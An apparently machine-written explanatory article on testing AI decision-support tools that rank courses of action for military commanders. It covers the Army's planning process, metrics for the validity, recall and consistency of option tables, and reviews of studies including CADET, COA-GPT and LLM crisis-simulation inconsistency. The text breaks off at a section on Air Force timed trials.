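# Testing AI tools that propose ranked courses of action to military commanders

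## What an option table is and what has to be tested

Military headquarters plan a mission by working out several ways to carry it out, comparing them, and asking a commander to choose. Some software now does part of this work. An officer enters the mission, the available forces and a description of the ground, and the program returns an option table, which ranks several candidate plans and gives estimates such as time, cost and risk for each. Such a program is a decision-support system (DSS), meaning that it proposes or assesses options but a person makes the decision.

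The main attraction is speed. COA-GPT is an experimental US Army tool that went to a large field exercise in California in July 2026. Its developers claim in the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) that it could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The announcement gives no test results. Timing the tool would test the claim about speed, but judging whether the plans in the table are any good takes several different tests.

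### Courses of action and the seven planning steps

Each candidate plan is a course of action (COA). The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a handbook for staff officers, defines a COA as "a broad potential solution to an identified problem". The staff presents it as a sketch and a written statement, which together cover who does what, when, where and why for each subordinate unit. A COA is less detailed than an order, which contains what units need to know to act and which the staff completes only after the commander has chosen a COA.

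The Army arrives at that choice through the military decision-making process (MDMP), which has seven steps:

1. Receipt of mission. The headquarters alerts its planners, collects maps and higher orders, and works out how much time it has.
2. Mission analysis. The staff establishes the facts, the assumptions and the problem to solve, and proposes the criteria for judging options later.
3. COA development. The staff draws up options and drops any that fail a screening.
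4. COA analysis. The staff talks each option through, plays it as a war game of action, reaction and counteraction, or runs a computer simulation, looking for what would go wrong.
5. COA comparison. The staff scores the options against the criteria and recommends one.
6. COA approval. The commander picks an option, changes one, or rejects them all and sends the staff back to step 3.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff turns the chosen option into an order and hands it to the people who will run the operation.

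The screening in step 3 commonly checks whether each option is feasible with the resources available, acceptable (worth the cost or risk), suitable (it solves the problem and is legal and ethical), distinguishable from the other options, and complete from start to finish. Distinguishability has to be judged across the whole list, because five convoys on five nearly identical roads are really one option. The other four criteria apply to one option at a time.

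All this takes time that headquarters rarely have. As a rule, the commander leaves at least two-thirds of the available time for subordinate units to prepare. For a moderately trained staff, the U.S. Army allows 30 to 45 minutes to set up a war game, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. At that pace, playing one option through three turns takes two to two and a half hours, and playing three options takes most of a working day.

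The military decision-making process (MDMP) is still the primary planning process for division staffs, according to Harrell (2026) in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on large-scale combat operations. He also reports that observers at division exercises typically see concepts leave the planning cell without any course-of-action analysis. The realistic alternative to a tool's table is therefore often a hurried human plan, and an evaluator who compares the tool with a full textbook MDMP may be holding it to a standard that working staffs don't meet.

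### Where software enters the process

A tool can generate options during development, play them out during analysis, or score and rank them during comparison. A ranked table with a time and a cost in every row appears to cover all three steps at once. Harrell objects when human staffs try to merge development and analysis in a single meeting, because analysis needs finished options to work on. A similar concern applies to software. The "20 hours" in a table may come from a simulation, from distance divided by average speed, or from a language model that produced a plausible number, and it looks the same in each case. An evaluator needs to know where the figure came from before deciding how to test it.

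When courses of action are compared, the U.S. Army treats the scoring matrix as a starting point for discussion between commander and staff, and wants the commander to hear about any significant disagreement among the staff. An option table that gives a single ranking leaves out this disagreement unless its designers add a place for it.

Staff colleges are trying software at several of these points. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that used large language models in the war game of step 4. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment on step 2 at the same college, which compared a staff of 14 students with two students assisted by AI agents.

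Early entry matters because later steps inherit earlier mistakes. In an older handbook on the MDMP, the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that errors made early "become increasingly problematic as planning continues". For example, a brigade may be recorded in step 2 as having 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough for another 24 hours of movement. If that figure is wrong, every option developed in step 3 will rest on it, and even a sound option generator will produce bad plans. If the test records only those plans, evaluators will attribute the fault to the generator instead of the fuel figure.

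### Three ways to generate options

The oldest of the three approaches uses rules that break each kind of task into smaller ones. For example, "move supplies by road" becomes load, drive, refuel and unload. The program then gives each subtask a unit, a route and a time slot, and adds tasks where its estimates show they are needed, such as a second refuelling stop on a long route. CADET, an Army-funded prototype of the late 1990s, worked this way. An evaluator can often trace a bad step to the rule behind it, but omissions are harder to spot. If nobody wrote a rule for barges, for instance, the table will not include them.

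An optimiser starts from a mathematical statement of the problem. If x(i, j) is the number of loads that vehicle type i carries on route j, and c(i, j) is the cost of one such load, the program looks for the values of x that minimise the total cost, the sum of c(i, j) · x(i, j), under certain constraints: the loads must add up to what the base needs, no vehicle type may exceed its capacity, and no route may take longer than the deadline allows. An exact method gives the best answer to the problem as written, but the real problem may differ. An optimiser with no constraint for a bridge's weight limit will route heavy trucks across it. The second- and third-best answers, which would fill the rest of the option table, are often the best answer with two trucks swapped. Such options fail the Army's test of distinguishability, so designers have to make the program search for options that really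 differ.

The newest approach uses a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to generate text of its own. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave such a model excerpts of military doctrine and a description of the mission, and it returned several options that a user could refine in ordinary language. Such a model can draw on ideas that nobody wrote down as rules. But unless the designers add a separate check, there is no guarantee that the trucks in a plan can carry their load.

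A planning tool's answers may also vary from one run to the next. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) repeated a conversation with Microsoft Copilot on another day, and the list of suggestions changed for no apparent reason. This is weak evidence about the planning tools of 2026, because the model was GPT-4 Turbo, now well out of date, and the question was which military documents would benefit from a summary. But an evaluator can easily check a planning tool for this variation by entering the same mission twenty times and comparing the twenty tables.

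Johansson and Riihonen also thought it unclear whether language models add much to existing logistics software, and expected that using them there would mean connecting them to other tools. Systems that combine language models with other software are likely for other planning tasks too. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) points to earlier proposals for AI war-gaming platforms that evaluate options, and to language models as a newer way to generate them. In a combined system, one program may write the options while another supplies the figures for hours and dollars, and each can fail separately.

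### The resupply example and the five questions

Consider a fictional case. A base has lost its normal supply line and needs a fixed load of supplies. The tool returns this table, ranked by speed:

| Rank | Option | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: by air | 6 hours | $900,000 |
| 2 | B: by road | 20 hours | $200,000 |
| 3 | C: by sea and road | 30 hours | $120,000 |

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, argues against benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong and report a percentage, because planning "rarely admits a single correct answer". An option table can still be good or bad in five separate respects, and each has its own test.

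Testers have to check that each option can be carried out. If the road option B needs crosses a bridge too weak for loaded trucks, B is unworkable, however reasonable its 20 hours and $200,000 look. This can happen even when options A and C are sound and the ranking is what the commander asked for. Testers can check this from facts about the bridge and the trucks, without judging which option is best.

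Now suppose the bridge holds, so all three options work. The table may still be missing a good option. Suppose only a tenth of the load is urgent, such as medicines and water filters. If costs rise in proportion to the load, flying that tenth costs $90,000 and trucking the rest costs $180,000. For $270,000, the urgent supplies arrive in 6 hours and everything else in 20. Many commanders would prefer this split delivery to anything in the tool's table, so the table is a poor one even though every row is correct. Checking A, B and C would not reveal the missing option. Human planners look for such combinations, and the U.S. Army explicitly lets a commander build a new COA from parts of several others.

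An evaluator who checks only whether the options are feasible and correctly ranked can pass a table whose estimates are wrong. Suppose the convoy in option B really takes 28 hours, longer than the table says. The trip is still possible, and the ranking by speed is still correct, since 28 hours is less than 30. But if the base runs out of water after 24 hours, an officer who chose B relying on the printed figure has left the base without water for four hours.

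The ranking can be wrong even when every number is exact. Suppose the limit is still 24 hours and the convoy again takes 20 hours. A and B both arrive in time, and B costs $700,000 less. If the commander wants the cheapest delivery that meets the limit, B should rank first, but the tool puts A first because it ranks on speed alone.

Even if the tool is told to weigh both time and cost, the order of the options depends on the scoring method. The U.S. Army describes several. In one, each option is ranked on each criterion and the lowest total wins. A ranks first on time and third on cost, B ranks second on both, and C ranks third on time and first on cost, so all three tie on 4. In another, the worst value on a criterion scores 0, the best scores 100, and the rest fall in proportion between them. With the same data, B scores 41.7 for time and 89.7 for cost, and wins with a total of 131.4 against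 100 each for A and C. The Army criticizes adding ranks because it distorts the differences between options, so that one gallon of fuel can end up counting the same as one casualty.

The remaining test is whether the officer decides better with the table than without it. A table can pass every check so far and change nothing, because the officer would have sent the convoy anyway. A faulty table can also do no harm, if the officer drove over the weak bridge last week and so knows to strike out option B. The result depends on how much people rely on the advice, and they can rely on it too much or too little.

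Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. An officer with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem that the tool did not flag.

Algorithm aversion is relying on automated advice less than its accuracy warrants. Researchers measure it in different ways, so a reported finding of aversion is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the study used.

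Military writers tend to worry more about officers relying too much on the tool than about officers ignoring it. Gallitelli (2025), for example, warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* against over-reliance on algorithmic outputs in the MDMP. But either error can lead to worse decisions than officers could make by using the tool well. Suppose that officers working alone pick the best available option in 85 missions out of 100, and that the tool's top row is the best option in 80. Officers who always take the top row will fall from 85 to 80, while officers who ignore the tool will stay at 85. But if the tool is right in 10 of the 15 missions that the officers would have got wrong, officers who could recognise those 10 and otherwise kept to their own judgement would reach 95. The tool's score is 80 in all three cases, so that score alone can't be used to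 predict which result a headquarters will get.

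## Defining a correct option and a complete list

An evaluator can say that a tool ranked the best option first in 80 of 100 missions only if they know which option was best in each mission. Planners rarely know this, because a headquarters carries out one plan and nobody finds out how the others would have gone. Even the outcome of that one plan is weak evidence of its quality, since chance events such as good weather or a landslide can determine whether a convoy gets through, however carefully it was planned.

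Several plans may also be right at once. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025), written by a retired US Army major who has taught the MDMP, gives this as the reason for developing three courses of action when the commander will pick only one. The other two can serve as fallback plans, or as deception plans that an opponent will believe, because they too could have achieved the mission. An answer key with one right answer per mission would mark both of them wrong.

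Testers need a standard for judging options rather than an answer key. An option is correct if the force could carry it out with the means it has and if it would meet the stated requirements. *AJP-5*, NATO's planning doctrine, requires the same two things of every course of action. The validity rate is the number of correct options divided by the number the tool proposed.

Two tools with the same validity rate can differ in how many officers see an invalid row. Suppose a tool produces 100 tables of three rows each, one for each officer, and 270 of the 300 rows are valid, a rate of 90%. If the 30 invalid rows fall in 30 different tables, 30 officers will see one, but if they all fall in ten tables, only ten officers will. A tester should report the validity rate, the share of tables with at least one invalid row, and how often an invalid row was ranked first.

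### Turning the screening criteria into tests

Marine Corps University's *COA War Game*, a training module for planners, separates the five screening criteria in step 3 of the MDMP from a second set that the commander chooses, such as speed, risk and logistical supportability. Testers should do the same, using the five criteria to decide whether an option belongs in the table and the commander's criteria to decide where it ranks. Option A's $900,000 flight compares poorly with a $200,000 convoy, but the price doesn't make A invalid unless the commander has set a spending limit.

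Software can check some of this without any judgement about the plan. A rule checker is a program that compares each step of a plan with fixed limits, such as a truck's maximum load. The table shows how much it can check in the resupply mission.

| Criterion | What a rule checker can settle | What remains, and who or what can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Loads, range, fuel, bridge limits, timing, one truck with two tasks | Whether drivers can manage the road at night (expert); how one breakdown delays the rest (simulation) |
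| Suitable | Whether the planned arrival meets the deadline and the load meets the need | The chance of arriving in time when weather and traffic vary (simulation); whether the plan is lawful (legal adviser) |
| Acceptable | Whether the plan stays within any limit the commander has put as a number | Whether the result is worth the cost and risk (commander or expert) |
| Complete | Blank entries, such as a task with no unit or no start time | A necessary task that nobody listed (expert) |
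| Distinguishable | Rows with identical routes, vehicles and timings | Whether a difference between two rows matters (expert) |

The wording of a criterion can change the result. Brender calls a plan infeasible if it needs more resources than the unit has or can get. A checker that counts only the trucks the unit already has will reject a plan to hire five more, even if the unit could hire them. Before the test, someone has to list the resources the unit could obtain and how long each would take to arrive.

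Suitability also needs a numerical threshold. Brender considers a plan suitable if its risks are low enough to give the force a better than 50% chance of success, which is a low threshold for delivering water. If the convoy arrives within the 24-hour limit in 60 out of 100 simulated runs of option B, B passes Brender's test, but a commander who wants 95% would reject it. NATO also warns that simulation models simplify reality and that their results are only as good as the figures fed into them.

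Brender's method relies on measurable quantities and leaves out acceptability and completeness. Completeness is partly a matter of form, so a checker can assess much of it. Acceptability is harder to check because it depends on what a particular commander will accept. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes US joint doctrine as official advice, subordinate to the commander's judgement. A useful checker therefore separates limits that nobody can waive, such as the strength of a bridge, from limits that a commander can, such as a rule against driving at night. Breaking a waivable limit should produce a warning that an officer can overrule.

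A checker also needs a third verdict, "unknown", besides pass and fail. It should return "unknown" for option B if the map gives no weight limit for the bridge. If 150 of 200 options pass, 30 fail and 20 are unknown, the validity rate is between 75% and 85%. Counting the unknowns as passes would give 85%, and would inflate the rate most for the tool with the worst map.

The checker's facts should come from a source other than the tool's database. If that database lacks the bridge's weight limit, a checker that relies on it will miss the same fault as the tool. Testers should also try the checker on plans with known faults and on plans known to be sound before relying on it.

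### One truck with two tasks

Suppose the tool's makers respond to the criticism in the previous section by adding the split delivery as option D. An aircraft takes the urgent tenth of the load, including medicines that must stay cold, and trucks take the rest, including frozen food. The depot has only one refrigerated truck, and the plan gives it two jobs at once. It must drive the medicines to the airfield from the start until hour 1.5, and it must also carry the frozen food in the convoy, which leaves at the start and arrives at hour 20.

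A checker that looks at the tasks one at a time finds nothing wrong. The depot has one refrigerated truck, which is enough for either the airfield run or the convoy when each is checked separately. The aircraft can lift its share, the bridge can bear the trucks, both deliveries meet their deadlines, and the total comes to $270,000.

The fault appears only when the checker adds up what all the tasks need at the same moment. Let d(k, r, t) be the amount of resource r that task k uses at time t, and let S(r, t) be the amount available at that time. The plan must satisfy this condition for every resource and every moment:

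Σₖ d(k, r, t) ≤ S(r, t)

For refrigerated trucks during the first hour and a half, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so option D fails. The sum has to cover the tasks within a single option, because the headquarters will carry out only one. Adding up the trucks across A, B, C and D would reject sound tables.

This fault is easy to repair. The truck needs another hour and a half to drive back from the airfield, so the convoy can leave at hour 3 and arrive at hour 23, an hour before the limit. But the repair changes the figures in the table, and a delay of more than an hour would now leave the base without water. D is invalid as written, and the validity rate should count it as invalid. It is still useful to record separately that the idea was sound and the schedule wrong, because a developer would fix a scheduling error in a different part of the tool from the one that produced an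 unworkable plan.

### What a language model can grade

A rule checker needs tasks, times and quantities in a fixed format, but tools built on language models often write their options in prose. A second language model can convert the prose into entries for the checker. It can also grade the options directly, which is tempting when there are thousands of them and few experts to read them.

Zhang and Li (2025) provide some evidence on direct grading in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, a study of reports about simulated military operations. They had three language models write five types of report, first with a single instruction and then with a method that split the job into steps and added tools for calculation and charts. Three people and three other language models scored the reports out of 10. Practicality and the accuracy of the analysis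 each counted for 30% of the score, and completeness and layout each counted for 20%.

In all 15 comparisons, the people and the models both gave the higher average score to the step-by-step version. Across the 30 pairs of average scores, the human and model scores differed by about 0.35 points, and the largest gap was one point.

That result is less reassuring when the reports are separated by type. The models scored reports on a single simulated trial lower than the people did in all 12 cases, and scored reports that combined many trials higher than the people did in 16 of 18 cases. For one pair of reports by the strongest writing model, the people gave the single-trial report the higher score (8.97 against 7.87), while the models gave the higher score to the comparison of many trials (8.87 against 8.43).

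This is weak evidence about option tables. Zhang and Li graded reports rather than plans, used only three human graders, and gave no statistic for agreement between individual graders. One of the grading models came from the same DeepSeek family as one of the writing models. If the pattern also holds for option tables, an automated grader could help compare two versions of a tool on the same kind of mission, but its scores would be a poor basis for comparing an airlift with a convoy.

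Plans need a different marking scheme from theirs. With their weights, a report that scored 1 for accuracy and 10 for everything else would get 7.3 overall. An option that sends loaded trucks over a weak bridge should fail however well it is written, so each option has to pass the rule checker before any scores are averaged.

A language model can reasonably look for a missing start time, find two sentences that contradict each other, or suggest that two differently worded rows describe the same plan. It can't tell whether the bridge will hold without being given its limit, and it can't decide what risk a commander should accept. To test whether it notices the refrigerated truck's two jobs, testers can give it the faulty and repaired versions of option D, in the same polished prose, and see whether the scores differ. They should repeat this with many kinds of fault and have experts mark a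 sample of the same plans.

### Measuring what the list leaves out

To look for options missing from the table, testers can ask several teams of experts to plan the same mission without seeing the tool's table or each other's work. The testers then remove invalid plans and duplicates, and pool the rest. Recall is the share of the pool that the tool also found:

recall = options in both the pool and the tool's table ÷ options in the pool

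Suppose two teams plan the resupply. One finds A, B, C and the repaired D. The other finds A, B and a new option F, which draws the supplies from an allied depot closer to the base. The combined pool holds five options. The tool found A, B and C, so its recall is 3/5, or 60%. If the testers give credit for its faulty version of D, recall rises to 80%, so they need to set the rule for faulty options before they see the results.

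This measure is flawed because experts miss options too. If neither team thinks of barges, the measure doesn't penalize a tool that also overlooks them or reward one that finds them. Adding the tool's own valid options to the pool fixes the second problem. The people who judge whether those options are valid should not know who wrote them, as the next section explains.

The overlap between teams' lists gives a rough estimate of how many options every team missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations by marking and releasing the animals in one catch, then counting how many marked ones appear in a second. The same formula works for options. If one team finds n₁ options, another finds n₂, and m appear in both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. Here that is 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6, one more than the pool contains, and the tool's recall against the estimated total is 50%.

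With numbers this small, one more shared option can change the estimate substantially. If the teams had shared three options instead of two, the estimate would have been four. The estimate also assumes that the teams find options independently. Officers from the same staff college tend to think of the same plans, which increases the overlap, lowers the estimated total and makes the tool's recall look better than it is. Testers can reduce these problems by using teams with different backgrounds and by estimating over many missions.

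Human lists may also contain options that nobody meant seriously. Brender describes staffs that develop the plan the commander already wants and add "two throwaways". If throwaways get into the pool, a tool will score higher on recall for proposing them too. Each team should therefore submit only plans it would be willing to carry out.

A tool can raise its recall by listing more options, so testers should compare tools at the same number of rows. They should also look at which options are missing. Suppose a commander wants the urgent supplies within 6 hours and the rest within 24. Only A qualifies in the tool's table, and it costs $900,000. The repaired D, which is missing from the table, would also qualify and would cost $270,000. Regret is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available, so an officer who picks A from the table has a regret of $630,000. Missing a different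 option might cause no regret but would lower recall by the same amount.

### Counting options that really differ

Suppose the tool also offers option E, which is option B with two trucks in a different order. E passes every check that B passes but gives the commander nothing new. Four of the five rows A to E are valid, but they contain only three distinct options.

To count consistently, testers can write down beforehand which features make two plans different. For a resupply, these might be the means of transport, the route, the source of the supplies and the order of the deliveries. Two rows that match on all of these count as one option. Rows B and E differ only in the order of trucks in the convoy, which isn't on the list, so they count as one option.

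Counting differences is harder when features vary by degree. A route 5 km north of option B's may be a near-copy of B, and a route another 5 km north may be a near-copy of that one, but after ten such steps the route runs through another valley. Testers need a rule for where a group of near-copies ends, such as requiring every route in a group to lie within 10 km of every other.

A more practical test is to check what would stop each option. Brender suggests building distinct courses of action from different answers to the same risk, and keeping the unchosen ones as fallbacks in case circumstances change. A fallback is useful only if it can still be carried out after the event that stops the main plan. A storm that grounds aircraft stops option A but leaves B and C available. B and C look quite different on paper because B goes by road and C by sea. But if C's trucks, after unloading at the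 port, have to cross the same bridge as B's convoy, closing that bridge stops both options, and a commander who kept C in reserve could not use it.

### Rerunning and rewording the mission

To compare the tables from twenty runs of the same mission, testers first group the near-copies and then compare all 190 pairs of tables. For each pair, the overlap is the number of distinct options that appear in both tables divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one run gives A, B and C and another gives A, B and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Testers should also record how often the top row changes, since many officers will look there first.

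A separate test changes the wording but keeps every fact. For example, "the base must have the load within 24 hours" becomes "deliver everything by this time tomorrow". The options should stay the same because the facts do. Changing a fact that ought to matter, such as the bridge's weight limit, is also worthwhile, because a tool could pass the rewording test even if it returned the same table whether or not the bridge can bear a truck.

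*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) reports tests of this kind on five general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers described a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked the models to recommend a course of action for the US president. The models answered in their own words, whereas earlier studies had made models choose from a fixed menu, which is easier to score but less like how a planner would use a model.

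For each model, the researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt and scored every pair with BERTScore. They repeated this 20 times. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, then matches it with the most similar word in the other text. The inconsistency score is 1 minus the BERTScore, so identical texts get 0 and unrelated ones get about 1.

To interpret the scores in between, they altered answers to a set of general questions in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and reordering words or sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as close as possible gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning at least somewhat.

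All five models gave answers that differed in meaning by this standard. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. Both turned to the United Nations, but one recommended withdrawing a damaged ship and sending no more personnel for the moment, while the other recommended a hotline between the two governments and $200 million for faster delivery of defence systems. Replacing the countries' names with colours made no significant difference for most models. The answers became more alike when the researchers added a specific incident to respond to, perhaps because fewer responses then made sense, as they suggest.

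Part of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. The main experiment used the default, 1.0. When the researchers lowered it to 0.2 for the four OpenAI models, the answers became more consistent, but their inconsistency scores were still higher than they expected for texts with the same meaning. Even a temperature of zero may not remove all the variation. The researchers left Claude out of a later experiment because Anthropic did not guarantee identical answers at that setting.

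In that later experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and took one answer to each at temperature zero. The answers still differed more than texts with the same meaning should. The researchers write in their abstract that equivalent rewordings can cause more inconsistency than random sampling for most models, but their detailed results give less support to this. Rewording alone caused significantly less inconsistency than rerunning the same prompt at temperature 1.0, and about as much as rerunning it at 0.2, or less for GPT-4. Larger changes, to the crisis, the countries or the model's role, had effects closer to those of temperatures between 0.6 and 0.8 for most models. But as the researchers acknowledge, a different crisis may call for different advice, so that part of the experiment can't show that the models were unreliable.

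The study's results for particular models are now mainly of historical interest, since all five models date from 2024 or earlier. It covered one main scenario and did not measure how much human advisers would have differed on the same question. The design is still useful, and the code is public, so a tester could repeat the study on a current tool. For an option table, though, comparing the distinct options is better than comparing the text, because changing "20 hours" to "28 hours" barely alters a sentence but puts the convoy past the 24-hour limit.

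If a tool offers options A, B and C on one run and A, B and a valid D on the next, both tables may be sound, and together they are more complete than either alone. This variation matters to the officer because it affects the chance of seeing D. If D appears in 5 of 20 runs, an officer who runs the tool once has about a 25% chance of seeing it. Three independent runs would raise that chance to about 58%, but would also produce more rows to check and more near-duplicates to remove.

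## Comparing the tool's options with those of human staffs

Whether a validity rate of 80% is good depends on whether the headquarters' own staff would have reached 50% or 95%. Evaluators therefore need plans from people as well as from the tool. They can compare the two through blind grading, in which experienced officers mark a mix of plans without knowing which came from a program. They can also run a timed trial, in which people and software are given the same kind of problem and the testers record how long each took and how many of the options would work.

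The makers of CADET, the rule-based Army prototype, tested it with blind grading in the early 2000s, and the US Air Force ran a series of timed trials in 2025. The CADET experiment was small, but its makers described it in enough detail for readers to check the conclusions. The Air Force's published numbers are more striking, but it has explained much less about how it got them.

### Blind grading in the CADET experiment

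A planner gave CADET a course of action as a sketch and a short statement, and CADET worked out the details, often several hundred separate actions. The experiment therefore tested how well CADET filled in a plan, and could not show whether a program would have thought of the split delivery in the resupply example.

*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) compares synchronization matrices that exercise staffs wrote by hand with matrices produced by CADET. A synchronization matrix is a chart with time periods across the top and functions such as logistics and intelligence down the side. The researchers took five scenarios from US Army exercises, all brigade offensives with different terrain, forces and plans, and gave CADET the original sketch for each. A retired Army officer then reviewed CADET's matrices and changed or deleted at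 most 2–3% of the entries. The comparison was therefore between a staff and CADET with a human editor, which is how the designers expected officers to use it.

In a few cases the written statement of the plan was missing, so the researchers reconstructed it from the sketch and the staff's matrix. This may have helped CADET, because its instructions then drew on a plan that human planners had already finished.

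The researchers also wanted to know whether officers would mark a plan down for looking computerised, so they presented each plan in two styles. They standardised the terms and corrected the spelling in copies of the staff plans to make them look machine-made, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to copies of CADET's plans. Five scenarios, two sources and two styles made 20 packages.

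Nine Army and Marine officers, most of them senior and on active duty, each graded four randomly assigned packages, each from a different scenario. The researchers did not tell the judges how the plans had been produced. Judges gave each plan three grades out of 10, one for correctness and feasibility, one for completeness and thoroughness, and one for how it compared with typical Army work. The instructions defined a grade of 5 as the typical quality of current practice.

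*Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) reports average grades of 4.4 for the staff plans and 4.2 for CADET's, with a standard deviation (how widely the grades spread around their average) of about 2.0. CADET had the higher average in two of the five scenarios, the lower in two, and tied in the other.

A staff of four or five officers working for three to four hours spends about 16 person-hours on such a matrix. CADET took less than two minutes and the person editing its output took about 20, for a total of roughly 0.4 person-hours, or a fortieth of the labour. The commander's wait falls less, to about a tenth, because staff officers work at the same time. Both comparisons are rough because the researchers had no record of the hours these staffs worked and relied on estimates from people who knew similar exercises. They also left out the time it took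 to enter the sketch into CADET.

### What a difference of 0.2 points can show

Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saved time "without loss of quality". The data don't support so firm a statement. Nine judges with four packages each produced 36 gradings, or about 18 for each source. The standard error measures how much the difference between the two averages would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment:

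2.0 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.3 points either way. CADET's average was 0.2 points lower than the staffs', so the interval runs from 1.5 points worse to 1.1 points better. This result is consistent with the plans being equally good, but also with CADET's being a full point worse.

With so few gradings, the real difference would have to be about 1.9 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Counting the scenarios the tool won doesn't help either, because a tool that loses seven scenarios in ten in the long run would still win at least two out of four about 35% of the time.

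These figures also assume that the gradings are independent, but each judge supplied four, and all 36 covered the same five scenarios. The uncertainty about how CADET would do on new missions is therefore probably larger.

To claim that a tool's plans are as good as a staff's, testers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. If they would accept half a point either way, and the standard deviation is again 2.0, they need about 123 gradings for each source, nearly seven times as many as the CADET experiment had. Even that would be enough only if the two averages were exactly equal.

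### Why the judges disagreed

The judges' comments showed significant disagreement about the same plan. A standard deviation of 2.0 reflects both this disagreement and real differences in quality between plans, and the experiment had too few judges per package (1.8 on average) to separate the two well.

The distinction matters when testers decide how many judges to recruit. A standard deviation of 2.0 is a variance of 4. Suppose that 1 of the 4 comes from differences between plans and 3 from differences between judges. With k judges per plan, the share of the variation in average grades that reflects the plans themselves is:

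1 ÷ (1 + 3/k)

With one judge the figure is 25%, with three it is 50% and with nine it is 75%. Testers therefore need many judges per plan to find out which particular plans are good. If they only want to know whether the tool beats the staff on average, it is usually better to spread the same number of gradings over more missions.

Some of the disagreement was about detail. CADET's matrices were larger than the staffs', and some judges strongly disliked them. Their comments suggested they thought staff officers had wasted time on needless detail. Because the blinding hid which plans were CADET's, judges penalised it for staff time that it had not used. Testers could cut both sets of plans to the same level of detail, but officers using the tool would still have to read the long version. A simpler remedy is to tell the judges to ignore how long a plan might have taken to write.

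Presentation may also have mattered. The table gives the average grade for each combination of source and style. Kott and colleagues report the averages for the plans in their original style, and the other two are estimates based on the overall averages.

| Source | Style | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Original, handmade | 3.9 |
| Staff | Edited to look machine-made | about 5 |
| CADET | Original, machine-made | 4.4 |
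| CADET | Edited to look handmade | about 4 |

The researchers found no bias against plans that looked computerised. The staff plans in fact scored about a point higher on average after someone corrected their spelling and made their terms uniform. Each average comes from only about nine gradings, so the margin of error on that difference is about two points and it may be chance. But the risk that judges will reward tidy writing is greater with today's language models, which write tidy prose whether or not the plan works. Putting every plan into one template before the judges see it would remove most of that risk.

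The judges also gave real Army plans an average below 5, the grade meant to indicate a typical plan. Perhaps the judges were strict, or perhaps these plans were poor. A tester who had shown them only CADET's plans would have concluded from its score of 4.2 that the tool fell short of current practice. To avoid this error, the same judges need to grade human plans mixed in with the tool's.

An average grade can hide a fatal fault, so judges should also mark yes or no for whether the force could carry out the plan as written, and name the fault if it could not. Testers can then compare the staff's validity rate, the share of plans marked yes, with the tool's.

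### The planning teams at Fort Leavenworth

Grading finished plans does not measure how people work with the tool. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes an experiment in which the Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, gave planning teams CADET and several companion programs.

Accounts of the experiment's size differ. Kott and colleagues mention two teams of eight officers each, which would make 16, while Rasch and colleagues describe two groups of four, or eight in all. Eight is almost certainly right, because the account by Rasch and colleagues is earlier and much more detailed, and Rasch worked at the laboratory that ran the experiment.

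The officers were majors and lieutenant colonels with 11 to 23 years of service. They trained on the software for four hours on the first day. On the second day one group planned a mission by hand and the other used the software, and on the third day they swapped methods and planned a similar mission. Each group had to deliver three courses of action in outline and one in full detail. Swapping is useful because both methods then benefit equally from an unusually able group and from the practice everyone gains on the second day.

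The plans made with the software and by hand led to roughly the same estimates of mission time and friendly losses. The software could save a team several hours, mostly in the detailed analysis, but entering the plan into the computer could take as long as drawing it by hand. Rasch and colleagues say they can't claim statistical relevance. Two groups worked over two days, which gave only two results per method, and the group that began by hand had to remember its software training for an extra day.

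The officers edited only 10–15% of the entries in the software's matrix, which the researchers took as a sign that they agreed with the rest. But the officers also had difficulty understanding the matrix, which was unusually large, so they may have missed faults in it. Adding known mistakes to the matrix would have shown which explanation was right.

The researchers also found no evidence that the software made plans less imaginative, but it had little opportunity to do so because the officers drew the courses of action themselves. A modern tool that proposes the options could make plans less imaginative, and the Leavenworth result is not evidence against that.

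### The Air Force's timed trials of 2025

The Air Force's trials are called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Teams of programmers from industry and the Air Force built planning tools in Las Vegas in about two weeks, then tested them with military operators on unclassified scenarios.

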